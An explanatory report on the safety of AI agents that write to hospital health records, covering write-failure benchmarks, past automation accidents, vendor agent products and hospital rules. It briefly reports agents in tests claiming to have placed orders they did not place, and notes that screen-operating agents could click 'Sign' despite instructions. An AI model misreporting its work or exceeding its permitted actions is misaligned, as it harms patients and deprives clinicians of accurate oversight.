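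*MedGuardBench* (2026) comes closer to checking real prescriptions, using 5,001 prescriptions that cover 87 drugs, each written for a particular patient. It found that existing safety models react more to superficial cues than to the patient's details. The researchers trained their own models to link each risk to a fact about the patient, but these still raised many false alarms. Some versions warned of several kinds of risk per patient, and only 27% to 41% of those warnings named a correct kind. The researchers suspect that the models learned to treat any extra detail as a danger because the invented patients in their training data were so simple.

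### When a write times out

Rules and reviewing models check what an agent proposes to write, but they do not show whether the record saved it. Suppose the agent sends the potassium order and the connection fails before a reply arrives. The record may have saved the order, or it may never have received it. The agent gets the same error message in both cases, even though they require different responses.

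| What happened | If the agent retries | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Order saved, reply lost | Two orders | One order |
| Order never saved | One order | No order |

Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, built a test for this and five other technical faults, including outdated results and results that belong to another patient. The test, MedToolFault, uses MedAgentBench tasks on a server that actually saves the writes. MedGuard is a program between the agent and the record that tries to recover from the faults. Before sending an order, it searches for equivalent orders the patient already has. If the reply gets lost, it searches again. One new order means the write succeeded, so MedGuard does not repeat it. If there is no new order, it tries the write once more. If it finds several new orders, or the search fails, it leaves the matter unresolved.

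The researchers tested nine versions of small language models, which a hospital could run on its own machines. In 60 cases per model, the record system saved the write but its reply never arrived. Qwen3-8B created 51 duplicates when the software simply retried after an error, and five when the software let the model decide whether to retry. With MedGuard, none of the nine models created duplicates.

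MedGuard also helped with the other faults. On tasks that a model could complete when nothing went wrong, faults made it fail 32% to 68% of the time. MedGuard raised the success rate on those tasks by 14 to 47 percentage points, depending on the model. Success required a correct answer, the right change to the record and no forbidden change. In a later experiment with four models, the researchers gave the agents a written checklist for doing their own checks of results and writes. Three of the four did clearly better with MedGuard than with the checklist, so enforcing the check in software seems to work better than asking the agent to make it.

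However, some models made more forbidden changes with MedGuard than without it. Forbidden changes include writes to the wrong patient, unnecessary orders and wrong content. The table gives the number of cases with a forbidden change, out of the 202 that required a write.

| Model | Without MedGuard | With MedGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 67 | 5 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 73 | 48 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36 | 13 |
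| Llama-3.1-8B | 125 | 174 |
| Phi-4-mini | 22 | 71 |

Llama and Phi were the weakest of the nine models even without faults. The increase probably occurred because MedGuard helps writes go through without checking whether their content is correct, so more of a weak agent's incorrect writes go through. A hospital would need to combine MedGuard with checks on the content.

On an additional set of tasks, MedGuard reduced Qwen3.5's forbidden changes from 12 to none, but the number of cases the agent completed correctly fell from 481 to 297 out of 732. When the agent sent a faulty search, MedGuard replaced the record's explanation of the error with a general failure message, and the agent kept repeating the same search and never made the write. Hong and colleagues' agent, by contrast, received a specific reason with each block and completed slightly more tasks than before.

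MedGuard's method assumes that a saved order shows up immediately and that nobody else is writing to the chart. Zhan and colleagues tested four models in cases where these assumptions fail. When a saved order stayed hidden from the next search, all four models failed in all 60 cases. When another user entered an equivalent order at the same moment, the best model succeeded in only half of the cases. On a busy ward, MedGuard might therefore attribute a physician's potassium order to the agent. Zhan and colleagues suggest having the record show which request created each entry, but they have not tested this.

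## What has happened when automated systems acted on patients?

Staff can correct a wrong entry in the record, but they can't always reverse its effects on the patient. Nobody can undo a swallowed dose, the removal of an organ, or a two-day delay in giving a needed antibiotic.

Irreversible actions differ in how much time they leave for a remedy. Someone who notices an insulin overdose within minutes can give the patient sugar. An oral potassium overdose usually takes longer to act, so staff may be able to treat it if a blood test or ECG detects it. Once a patient has received a dose of radiation, no treatment can remove it.

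Automated systems can harm patients by acting, as when a machine gives an overdose, or by failing to act, as when an order never arrives. Failures to act are usually harder to notice. If a system wrongly cancels an order, for example, the pharmacist and nurse have nothing to question. Both kinds of failure have caused serious harm, but some automated systems have adjusted drugs safely. Most of these systems followed fixed rules and did not use a language model.

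### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Four of the patients died and two had lifelong injuries, according to the engineering magazine Create Digital.

The Therac-25 could treat a patient directly with a weak beam of electrons, or fire a much stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. The strong beam was extremely dangerous if the target was not in place. The earlier Therac-20 had hardware interlocks, physical devices that keep the beam off when the parts are in the wrong position. The manufacturer left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

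At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly changed the entry to electrons. The screen showed the correction, but the software missed changes made during the eight seconds or so that the machine took to set its magnets. The machine fired the strong beam without the target. It then paused, displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received far too little radiation. The operator was used to harmless faults and pressed the key to continue, which gave the patient a second overdose. The manufacturer's engineers could not reproduce the fault, so the clinic began using the machine again, and within weeks it overdosed another patient.

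According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, the Therac-20 contained the same software error as the Therac-25, but its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. This is unusually good evidence for hard limits that do not depend on the software they restrain. Such limits may have become less common. Thirty years later, Leveson writes in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

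If the pharmacy stocks 20 mEq tablets, a nurse carrying out an agent's order for 200 mEq of potassium would have to hand the patient ten of them, and would probably stop to ask why. An ordinary dose that is wrong for the patient would not present this physical obstacle.

### The unknown queue

Leveson and Turner point out that the Therac-25 accidents were unusual because they involved coding errors. They write that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as a situation the designers left out or handled badly. A more recent case at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) fits this description, because the software did what its designers intended.

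In October 2020, the VA introduced a new health record, made by Cerner (now part of Oracle), at its hospital in Spokane, Washington. To order a test or appointment, a clinician had to pick a location from a list. The list included locations that the software could not match to that type of order. VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue* (2022), a report by the department's Inspector General, describes what happened when a clinician picked one of these. In simplified form:

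```
clinician signs:    follow-up psychiatric appointment
record shows:       order accepted
order goes to:      unknown queue
clinic receives:    nothing
```

Hospital staff did not know about this queue and could not open it directly. One VA leader compared it to a post office that stuffs undeliverable mail behind a bush instead of returning it to the sender. By June 2021, the record had failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders, of which 8,531 were for radiology and 2,512 for other services.

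VA reviewers carried out 1,286 assessments and identified 149 adverse events.

| Level of harm | Events | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 2 | A homeless patient at risk of suicide got no follow-up appointment. He later called a crisis line with a razor in his hand and had to go into hospital. |
| Moderate | 52 | A patient with swollen legs never received compression stockings and needed urgent care when the swelling got worse. |
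| Minor | 95 | A patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for an appointment with a clinical pharmacist. |

The VA defines minor harm as involving no injury, no extended stay and no higher level of care, so most of the 149 events were delays without a recorded injury. The Inspector General did not independently verify the VA's figures.

The VA's deputy secretary disputed the report. He blamed unfulfilled orders mainly on human error, and argued that the radiology orders should not be counted because they were not truly unfilled. Radiology staff with a particular level of access could find their orders in a "virtual room", so the other 2,512 may be a better count of the orders that were invisible to staff. On human error, the Inspector General answered convincingly that the VA's old record warned clinicians about an invalid order and would not let them sign it, while the new one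 accepted the same mistake and reported success.

An agent would have received the same false confirmation. Searching the record for the order might not have revealed the failure, because the order existed but had gone to the wrong place. A program like MedGuard, which checks whether the record saved a write, could therefore have counted the order as a success. To detect this failure, software would have to check that the clinic or laboratory had received the order, or that someone had scheduled the appointment.

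### What the VA has done since

A radiology technician reported missing orders four days after the record went live, and by the next day Cerner's staff had found more than 2,000. Cerner did not finish removing the unmatched locations until September 2021, and did not add a warning for clinicians until February 2022. On June 23, 2022, the official in charge of the program told the Inspector General that the work was complete and that the queue held 28 orders on average, but the Inspector General's staff had checked that morning and found 522.

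The Inspector General recommended a review of why the VA had not learned about the queue from Cerner, and an evaluation of the queue and the measures against it. VA OIG lists the first recommendation as closed in September 2022 without being carried out, and the second as implemented in February 2023.

The queue was one of many problems with the new record. *VA staff flag dangerous errors ahead of new health records expansion* (Donovan Smith and Butler) reports that by August 2025 the VA had linked the record to 4,601 cases of harm. The VA classed ten as catastrophic and 46 as major, and considered the record a possible factor in six deaths. A VA spokesman said that more than 99% of the cases involved no actual harm. That would leave at most about 46 harmful cases, but the VA's reviewers had placed 56 in the two most serious classes.

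One of the people who died was Raymond Sands, a 77-year-old veteran with advanced lung cancer who needed antibiotics. When his wife called, a pharmacy employee relied on the record and told her the antibiotics were in the mail. The tracking number belonged to another veteran's package, and Sands's antibiotics were waiting at a pharmacy nearby. He received antibiotics after a 36-hour delay and died eight days later. His cancer makes it hard to know how much the delay mattered, but the VA classed it as catastrophic.

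*More pharmacy problems endanger future of VA's health records system* (Shane, 2024) reports that federal watchdogs warned in 2024 of possible mistakes in the medication records of nearly 250,000 patients. An agent that read one of these records could carry a mistake into a new prescription.

The VA stopped introducing its new electronic health record at more sites in 2023 and resumed in 2026. *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, November 2026 testimony by Congress's audit office (GAO), reports that 13 more medical centers received the record in 2026 and that 26 are due to follow in 2027. VA officials said that the first four of these centers to be assessed, in Michigan, were generally meeting their targets. However, the VA has not fully implemented 11 of GAO's 18 recommendations. An association of VA physicians and dentists has asked for a pause and independent safety reviews (Graham,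 2026, *VA physicians' and dentists' association urges pause in new health record system*).

### Automatic stop orders

A record can also fail a patient by ending a treatment on schedule. An automatic stop order ends a drug after a set time unless a clinician renews it. Medicare's conditions require hospitals to stop any drug ordered without a duration or number of doses, after a reasonable time that the medical staff choose in advance. This protects patients from staying on a sedative or an antibiotic because everyone forgot about it, but it can also end a drug that the patient still needs. An invented example:

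```
day 1   physician orders a blood thinner with no end date
day 7   the record ends the order
day 8   the drug is no longer on the nurse's list
```

On day 8, the nurse gives every drug on the list and seems to have done everything right. If the patient develops a clot a week later, staff may not connect it with the missing doses. The harm is also hard to measure, because a hospital can easily count the drugs its record system stopped, but someone has to read the charts to learn which ones the patients still needed.

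The VA told Congress about a similar case, in which the record listed a patient's heart medicine in the wrong category and nobody refilled it. The patient was hospitalized with worsening heart failure. The cause was a classification error rather than a timer, but in both cases a necessary drug stopped without anyone deciding to stop it. Two patients also went without warfarin in the Philadelphia trial of a near-hard stop.

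A hospital can set its electronic record to alert the physician before a drug order expires, but it must also decide what happens if the physician does not reply. It is often safer to stop a strong painkiller but continue a drug that prevents seizures. An AI agent that cleans up old orders would also need instructions specific to each drug, because a general rule to "stop when in doubt" would harm some patients.

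### Insulin pumps that adjust themselves

Automated insulin delivery shows that software can safely give a dangerous drug. Too little insulin lets blood sugar climb, while too much can make a person unconscious within hours. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and software uses the readings to raise or lower the flow of insulin from a pump. The person normally still enters meals into the pump.

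In 2019, Sue Brown and colleagues published a six-month randomized trial of such a system in 168 people with type 1 diabetes. People who used it spent 71% of the time in the target glucose range, up from 61% before the trial. A comparison group with a sensor and a pump but no automatic control stayed at 59%. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar. One person using the automated system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by too little insulin.

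Limits on the dose help explain the safety record. The pump in that trial could add a correction dose at most once an hour, and it gave only 60% of the amount it calculated. These limits reduce the harm one false reading can do. If the sensor signal disappears for long enough, the pump returns to a rate the patient and clinician have programmed. The software can't remove insulin it has already given, but it can detect falling glucose, give less insulin, and sound an alarm so that the patient eats.

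The method is spreading beyond type 1 diabetes. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, describes it as becoming the standard approach for people with type 2 diabetes who need insulin. Bellini also reports that a fourth system has since received US clearance for them, and that a newer algorithm may work without the user announcing meals. The early evidence for this algorithm comes from a study of 24 adults with type 1 diabetes, who spent three weeks in each phase.

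### A voice assistant that adjusted insulin

Many people with type 2 diabetes inject long-acting insulin once a day and have no pump. Their doctors should adjust the dose often at first, but may see them only every few months. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a voice assistant could make these adjustments at home.

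A trial at four Stanford clinics randomly assigned 32 adults to usual care or to a voice assistant that adjusted their insulin doses for eight weeks. Before the assistant started, each patient's clinician chose a starting dose, a target range for morning glucose and rules for changing the dose. The patient then talked to an Amazon smart speaker for about two minutes a day, reporting the latest glucose reading and insulin dose. The software applied the clinician's rules and told the patient how much to inject. It also had rules for dangerously high and low readings.

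| | Voice assistant | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the right dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Patients at their glucose goal after 8 weeks | 13 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Average number of dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Insulin taken as directed | 82.9% | 50.2% |
| Mild episodes of low blood sugar | 11 | 10 |
| Severe episodes | 0 | 0 |

When a patient using the assistant had a mild episode, the software lowered the dose without waiting for a clinician. Clinicians could follow the data on a website, and they adjusted the instructions for four of the 16 patients.

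The benefit is large for such a small trial, but the comparison was with care that rarely changed the dose, so the trial doesn't show that the assistant chose better doses than an attentive clinician would have. The trial was also too small to estimate the risk of rare harm well. With no severe episodes among 16 patients, the true risk over eight weeks could still be as high as about 17%.

In a Chinese trial by Ying and colleagues, AI-assisted insulin dosing controlled glucose no worse than senior endocrinologists did, and adverse events did not increase, according to Consultant360's *AI-Based Insulin Decision System Matches Physician-Guided Therapy for Type 2 Diabetes*. More sophisticated software does not always help. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomized trials, describes a calculator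 that learned from a patient's earlier doses. It was safe but controlled glucose no better than an ordinary calculator. Patients accepted 78.7% of its mealtime doses, compared with 93.5% of the ordinary calculator's.

Some products have a clinician review every change. In a study of Dexcom Smart Basal, clinicians accepted 96.5% of 401 recommended doses unchanged, and no patient had severe low blood sugar, according to Innolitics' *Dexcom Smart Basal*. The recommendations may have been good, but the acceptance rate alone can't show whether the clinicians would have caught a bad one.

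### The assistant's successor

The assistant in the Stanford trial could talk, but fixed rules, not a language model, determined the dose. UpDoc, a commercial successor, also separates conversation from dosing. The US Food and Drug Administration's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes UpDoc as software that collects information from adults with type 2 diabetes by voice or text. A clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rules for changing the dose. Separate software calculates each new dose from those settings. The manufacturer may later make certain changes without a new clearance, including raising the highest dose a clinician can set, but the dosing must stay deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose.

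The FDA cleared the product in December 2025 as equivalent to an existing insulin calculator. The public summary marks clinical studies as "Not applicable", so the clearance rests on software and usability testing, not a new trial in patients. UpDoc (2026) announced an FDA clearance in June 2026. The company describes the product as the first medical software with patient-facing language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by a regulatory consultancy, cautions that the announcement might refer to a newer version than the one in the public summary.

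Innolitics argues that the main risk is now that the model will pass on the wrong facts, rather than invent a dose. Suppose a patient whose goal is below 130 reports a reading of "one fifteen" and the software records 150. If it relied on that reading alone, it might raise the insulin dose of someone who doesn't need more. UpDoc reduces this risk by averaging several readings. With two other readings of 115, the average would be about 127, still below 130. Averaging would not help, though, if the software misheard the patient every morning.

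UpDoc also appears to write to live records. Oxeon's *Are Doctors Getting Replaced?*, written by an investor in UpDoc, describes the software as ordering follow-up lab tests and documenting its work in the health record, with first deployments at Cleveland Clinic, Allegheny Health Network and UCSF Health. The Stanford trial tested the software's insulin adjustments but not its test orders or documentation.

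### What separates the safe systems from the harmful ones

| System | What it could do | How soon a mistake showed | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Deliver a beam of almost any strength | At once to the patient, but the screen showed an underdose | No hardware interlocks |
| Unknown queue | Lose many kinds of order | After days or months | Nothing at first |
| Automatic stop order | End many kinds of drug | Often when the patient got worse | A clinician's renewal, if someone remembered |
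| Insulin pump | Adjust one drug | Within minutes to hours | Dose limits and a programmed fallback |
| Voice assistant | Adjust one drug, once a day | Usually by the next morning's reading | The clinician's rules and maximum dose |

The insulin systems changed one drug toward one measurable target, and a new reading soon showed the result. Their designers also limited the harm a mistake could do. The VA's record handled orders for many services and had no similar reading to reveal a missed appointment. This comparison is informal, because disasters and successful trials both attract more attention than ordinary products. Insulin pumps can fail, and people in trials may get more support than other users.

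Fast feedback helps only if it is accurate and someone acts on it. The Therac-25 patient in Tyler felt the first overdose, but the operator trusted a screen that indicated an underdose. In the VA, the system falsely reported that the order had succeeded. A hospital should therefore confirm that an action succeeded with evidence from outside the system that performed it. For potassium, this could be a barcode scan showing that the nurse gave the dose and a blood test showing its effect.

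An agent that orders potassium replacement could share most of the insulin systems' advantages. It would order one drug, the hospital could set a maximum dose, and a blood test the next morning would show the result. It would still have to notify a named clinician when it couldn't finish. An agent that manages referrals is less likely to cause sudden harm, but its failures would be more like those of the unknown queue, because months can pass before anyone learns that a patient never saw the specialist.

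### Would anyone know if an agent had harmed a patient?

Public reports are unreliable evidence of whether a language-model agent has harmed someone by writing to a live record. At the VA, staff have to notice the harm, file a detailed report that includes which record system they used, and tick a box if they think the health record played a part. A safety officer then reviews the case. If a doctor signed an agent's wrong potassium order, a colleague might report it as the doctor's mistake and leave the box empty. Even a correct report would name the record system rather than the agent unless the form also had a field for agents.

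US rules on medical devices require manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, and hospitals have similar duties. These rules should cover UpDoc's insulin software, but they do not cover a hospital's own agent if it falls outside the legal definition of a device. Databases of AI incidents depend heavily on news stories, and reporters are unlikely to hear about a referral that an agent never placed. The Sands case became public more than two years after his death, through leaked or requested documents and a family willing to talk.

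A lack of reported cases would therefore be weak evidence that agents are safe. A hospital that traces its agent's writes can learn more from its own records, especially if it also reviews a sample of patients for treatments that the agent should have ordered but didn't. The VA's technician reported the lost radiology orders only after patients asked why nobody had scheduled their scans. Patients can ask about a missing scan only if they know to expect one, so telling them about each planned test or referral gives the hospital another way to find missing orders.

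## What do record vendors and hospitals let agents write today?

Most AI products that connect to American health records either read the chart or prepare drafts for a clinician to sign. Epic, Oracle, OpenAI and Heidi don't describe any of their agents as signing drug orders without a person, but some agents already message patients or handle parts of scheduling on their own. Epic's choices matter most because it holds 43.7% of the hospital records market, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026).

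Companies often announce plans and working products together. The table separates them as of December 2026.

| Product | What it may do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Healthcare, connected to Epic | Read only | Live for approved organizations |
| Epic's charting tool | Draft notes and orders | Live |
| Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent | Draft notes and orders | Live in the US |
| Heidi II | Draft documents and messages, sometimes on a schedule | Launched in October |
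| Pharmacy agent at Advocate Health | Read the chart and summarize it | Live |
| Infusion agents at Advocate Health | Carry out parts of scheduling and patient messaging | Live |
| Epic's Connectors | Act in other companies' software | Announced, with tools due in 2027 |
| Outside agents working in Epic | Not yet specified | Planned for 2027 |
| Epic's agents for routine visits | Not yet specified | Under exploration |

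### ChatGPT can read Epic but not write to it

OpenAI announced the connection in *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* on September 1, 2026. A clinician can ask what has changed since a patient's last visit, and ChatGPT summarizes the relevant parts of the chart and cites its sources. In some hospitals, ChatGPT can also appear inside Epic's screens.

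OpenAI's help page *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* describes the connection as "currently read-only", so the plugin cannot update records, place orders or message patients. The hospital's Epic team must first enable the connection and confirm which kinds of FHIR data it may read. Each clinician then signs in with their own Epic account, and no ChatGPT setting can give them access that Epic denies.

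OpenAI's sample questions identify the patient by record number or full name, and using a name risks a mix-up if two patients share it. A clinician can also paste ChatGPT's answer into a note, where the clinician would appear as its only author.

OpenAI reports that physicians rated 99.1% of ChatGPT's responses safe when it worked with connected records. The evaluation collected 4,363 ratings across 27 uses, such as reviewing medicines and preparing for visits, and about 39 of those ratings were not "safe". OpenAI was testing its own product, and it tested how well ChatGPT handles information from the chart, so the result is little guide to how safely ChatGPT would place orders.

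### Drafting orders from a conversation

In February 2026, Oracle (2026) added order drafting to an agent that already wrote visit notes. The agent listens to the conversation and drafts orders for lab tests, imaging, new and repeat prescriptions, and follow-up appointments. The physician then reviews and approves the orders.

Oracle's agent completes orders using the patient's earlier orders, the physician's favorites and the organization's preferences, as well as what the physician says. If a physician tells a patient "let's get your potassium up" without naming a dose, the agent might fill in the physician's usual 20 mEq, whereas a human scribe would have to ask. This saves typing, but it carries the same risk as the default doses that prescribers accepted without intending to.

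In an August announcement, Oracle (2026) added suggested billing codes, dictation and chart review, and repeated that clinicians are responsible for reviewing and signing all documentation. Oracle says the agent's notes have saved physicians more than 400,000 hours. Neither announcement includes figures on how often physicians correct or reject the draft orders, which would be more useful than hours saved to a hospital deciding how far to trust those drafts.

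In February, Epic released a similar tool, AI Charting, which Epic says drafts the note and queues up orders based on the conversation. One of the company's vice presidents told Healthcare Dive that Epic wants the tool to become "an active assistant in the room". By August, it was in use in more than 70 specialties, and 11 health systems were using it for nurses' charting at the bedside, according to Fierce Healthcare.

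Epic's AI also drafts replies to patients' messages. At BJC and Washington University in St. Louis, the AI never sends these replies itself, and a member of the care team always reviews, edits or discards the draft, according to the university's IT department.

### What "autonomous" agents do

Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* (2026) reports that Advocate Health is using "autonomous agents" in its inpatient pharmacy and to prepare infusion patients' charts. According to HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026), the pharmacy agent reads the patient's history, medicines and progress notes and writes a summary for the pharmacist verifying a drug order. The pharmacist still makes the decision, so the agent is less independent than "autonomous" suggests.

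Even so, the summary could weaken the pharmacist's review, which is an important check. If it doesn't mention that a patient's kidneys are failing, a pharmacist who relies on it may approve a dangerous potassium order. The risk is greater if the physician's draft and the pharmacist's summary come from similar models, because both might miss the same fact.

ECU Health in North Carolina uses another Epic agent to summarize charts for nurses who arrange transfers. The health system reports no hallucinations (invented facts) since the agent went live. That count would exclude any inventions staff did not notice and any facts the agent left out.

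Other agents complete writes themselves. Advocate's infusion agents automate parts of scheduling and of messaging through MyChart, Epic's patient portal. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI agents, explained*, Epic's director of AI describes an agent that finds an overdue vaccine in the chart and can notify the patient itself. If a pharmacy already gave the vaccine but did not report it, the message is wrong but probably harmless, since someone can catch the mistake before giving a second dose. UpDoc, the insulin software, seems to go further, since one of its investors says it orders follow-up laboratory tests.

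Oracle reserves its most independent agents for business tasks. *The Rise of the Autonomous Enterprise for Healthcare*, an essay by Oracle executive Leone, describes three levels of automation. At the first, agents recommend and people approve. At the second, agents make routine adjustments and refer difficult ones to people. At the third, agents carry out well-defined processes alone, such as restocking supplies and matching insurance claims. Leone does not propose that an agent that restocks the hospital's potassium tablets also order potassium for a patient.

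Oracle's product page describes several other functions as planned, including coordinating referrals, drafting requests for insurers' approval and tracking which patients are ready to go home. Oracle warns customers on the page not to base purchasing decisions on these functions.

### Epic's plans for 2027

Epic's Agent Factory lets hospitals build their own agents without writing code. Early adopters already use it, and Epic plans to make it widely available in 2027. Epic's vice president of data and research said some health systems had asked for a "sandbox" in which to invent their own tools (*Epic expands AI roadmap, previews Factory to build and orchestrate AI agents*, Fierce Healthcare, 2026). Hospitals that build agents will have to decide what each one may write, within whatever limits Epic builds in.

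In October, Epic announced Connectors, which let its agents find information and perform tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). Epic (2026) describes Connectors in the future tense, and the tools for connecting hospitals' own agents to outside products are due in 2027. An Epic agent could use Connectors to write to another company's system, so a hospital would need to check that system's permissions and logs too.

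Epic also plans to let outside agents into its own software. *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* (Deans, 2026) describes the November conference session where Antonia Papajani, who leads Epic's relations with outside developers, announced the plan. She did not give a release month or specify which clinical functions the agents could use, so they might get only read access.

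Both kinds of connection will use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications to connect to outside data and tools. It standardizes how an agent finds and calls functions, but the agent can do only what those functions allow. Suppose a hospital's record offered an agent these three functions, invented for illustration:

```
get_lab_results       read a patient's results
get_medications       read a patient's current drugs
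create_draft_order    prepare an order for a clinician to sign
```

The agent could draft the potassium order but could not sign it, because no function signs orders. Brendan Keeler, a consultant on connecting health records, likewise said at the session that "MCP is just an API", meaning a set of functions that one program offers to others. MCP can save a developer from building a new connection for every record system, but it does not add write functions that a vendor has withheld.

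Epic is also exploring agents for routine visits to reduce delays in getting appointments, according to *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* (Diaz, 2026). Since many visits end with an order, such an agent would need write permission or have to pass its proposals to a clinician. Epic's existing product for visits, Ergo Visit, leaves the clinician in charge. It summarizes the record and guides the clinician through the appointment, according to *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (Hughes, 2026). Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first health system to use it.

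Epic's track record suggests that hospitals should take its plans seriously but not rely on its dates. At its August meeting, the company reviewed 167 projects it had promised a year earlier. It had finished 84 on time, and most of the others were still in progress.

### Agents that operate the screen

In October 2026, Heidi, a company known for its AI scribe, launched agents that carry out tasks after a visit. According to Pennic (2026), in *Heidi II Launches Autonomous Clinical Agents to Execute 10M Weekly Visit Tasks*, the clinician describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent plans it, works through the practice's software and presents drafts for sign-off. Early uses include preparing charts for the day's patients, auditing referral letters and finding patients who are overdue for tests. Clinicians can also save a task as a "routine" that runs on a schedule across all their patients.

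Heidi's scribe identifies about 10 million follow-up tasks a week from 2.8 million patient interactions, or about 3.6 per interaction. If agents drafted all of these and a clinician spent a minute reviewing each, review would add more than three and a half minutes to the average interaction.

The agents can work across calendars, health records, patient portals and email by operating each program's screens. The software captures an image of the screen, a model generates the next click or text entry, and the cycle repeats. Developers use this approach when a record has no programming function for a task that a person can do on the screen. Keeler argued that it can sometimes reach more of a workflow than a programming interface can. Outpatient practices typically use four to six separate systems, which makes the approach more attractive. Seth Howard, Epic's head of research and development,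 countered that direct connections can be faster and cheaper to run, and are generally preferable where they exist.

The drawback for a hospital is that scopes do not limit what the agent does on the screen, and the record may log its work as the clinician's. An invented log entry for the same potassium order might look like this by each route:

```
through FHIR:    ward agent, for Dr. Lee    created draft order 88
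on the screen:   Dr. Lee                    created order 88
```

Limiting such an agent to drafts is also difficult. If Dr. Lee's account shows a "Sign" button, the agent can click it, even if its instructions forbid it. A hospital can avoid both problems by giving the agent its own account with a role that, like a scribe's, doesn't allow signing. It can also run the agent on a separate virtual computer, so that any log that records the workstation shows which entries came from there.

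Working through the screen has one safety advantage, because alerts designed for clinicians should appear as usual, though the agent might dismiss them. Those alerts may not appear for an order that arrives through an outside connection.

Heidi's agents are supposed to explain what stopped them when they cannot finish a task. If that works reliably, it would address a common failure in tests, in which agents report placing an order that they did not place. There seem to be no published figures on how often Heidi's agents correctly report what stopped them.

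### Hospitals' own rules

Some hospitals let agents do less than the software allows. Awesome Capital's *Kill switches, guardrails* (2026), a blog's repost of an April article in Becker's Hospital Review, describes the rules at several health systems. UCHealth in Colorado uses agents for administrative documentation, scheduling, billing and patient flow, but gives them no access to ordering. It also keeps full audit logs and has a switch that shuts an agent down immediately.

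UCHealth allows AI to prepare orders, as long as a clinician clicks to accept them. Richard Zane, its chief medical and innovation officer, attributed this limit to "regulation, liability, and culture, not by what the models can already do". But ability seems to be a limit too, because even the best models tested in November often failed to place the right orders in PhysicianBench.

Yale New Haven Health also sets different rules for clinical and administrative work. A person must stay involved whenever AI supports a diagnosis or clinical decision. For administrative work, agents may act alone once they have passed extensive human checks and met set benchmarks, and the health system audits them periodically. One of its agents already closes IT support tickets.

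Yale New Haven's chief digital health officer, Lee Schwamm, also worries that agents could get around role-based access. For example, if an agent runs under an account with broad permissions, a nurse could ask it to do something the nurse's own role forbids. To prevent this, the record system would have to check the permissions of the person asking as well as the agent's.

Other health systems were waiting to deploy agents. In April, Hoag in California had not deployed any, and its chief digital officer argued that the oversight needed for full deployment was not yet widely in place. The head of technology at Christ Hospital in Cincinnati was reluctant to start without an audit framework and trained staff. These accounts come from a few executives who agreed to talk to a reporter, so they do not show how common such rules are, and the hospitals may have changed their rules since.

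Existing rules may also not suit agents. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026) argues that most academic medical centers wrote their AI policies for software that gives advice. Such a policy might require a hospital to validate an agent's recommendations about potassium, but not to decide who can cancel the agent's orders or what happens if it stops halfway through a task.

### Who decides what outside software may write?

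Outside developers complain that record vendors make it hard to get the access they need. The news outlet STAT has reported such complaints from developers and hospital customers, and its reporter raised them with Epic at the November session. Keeler acknowledged that Epic had improved its support program, but said some developers still worry about how the agreement affects their intellectual property. The complaints are consistent with Wu and colleagues' account of how hard it is to get permission to place orders.

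Epic responds that it supplies the technology while patients and health systems choose the applications. "We can't be the gatekeepers of every application," Howard said. Papajani pointed out that developers can use Epic's public resources without its approval, and that it is hard to respond to anonymous complaints without details. Epic counts more than 3,700 connected apps, although that total does not show how many can write to records.

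Both sides can be right because they are talking about different decisions. A hospital decides whether to connect an app, but the vendor decides which functions the app can call. A hospital can refuse to let an agent use an Epic function for drafting drug orders, but it cannot grant that function if Epic doesn't offer it. In that case, a developer may have the agent work through the record's on-screen interface instead.

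Vendors have good reason to be careful about write functions, because a flaw in one could affect patients at many hospitals. But Epic also sells AI that competes with outside agents, so it benefits commercially when they cannot write. If the connections that open in 2027 let outside agents draft orders under the same checks as Epic's own charting tool, the developers' complaint will be much weaker. If outside agents can only read, Epic will need to explain why its own tool can draft orders safely and they cannot.

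## Can a machine lawfully prescribe, and what has Utah's trial shown?

In most of the United States, an AI system may prepare a prescription but not issue one, because state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals. Utah has made a temporary exception. Since January 2026, an AI built by Doctronic has been deciding whether to renew patients' prescriptions. The trial agreement could eventually let renewals reach a pharmacy before any physician has seen them. All results published so far come from a phase in which physicians reviewed every renewal first.

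### Prescribing law and device law

The FDA regulates medical products, including some software. An AI that prescribes is a product, but it also does the work of a state-licensed professional, so both the states and the FDA could claim authority over it.

Federal law exempts decision-support software from device regulation if it meets four conditions. It must not analyze medical images or signals. It must work from medical information such as the chart, and it must advise a health care professional, not a patient. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation, without having to rely mainly on the software.

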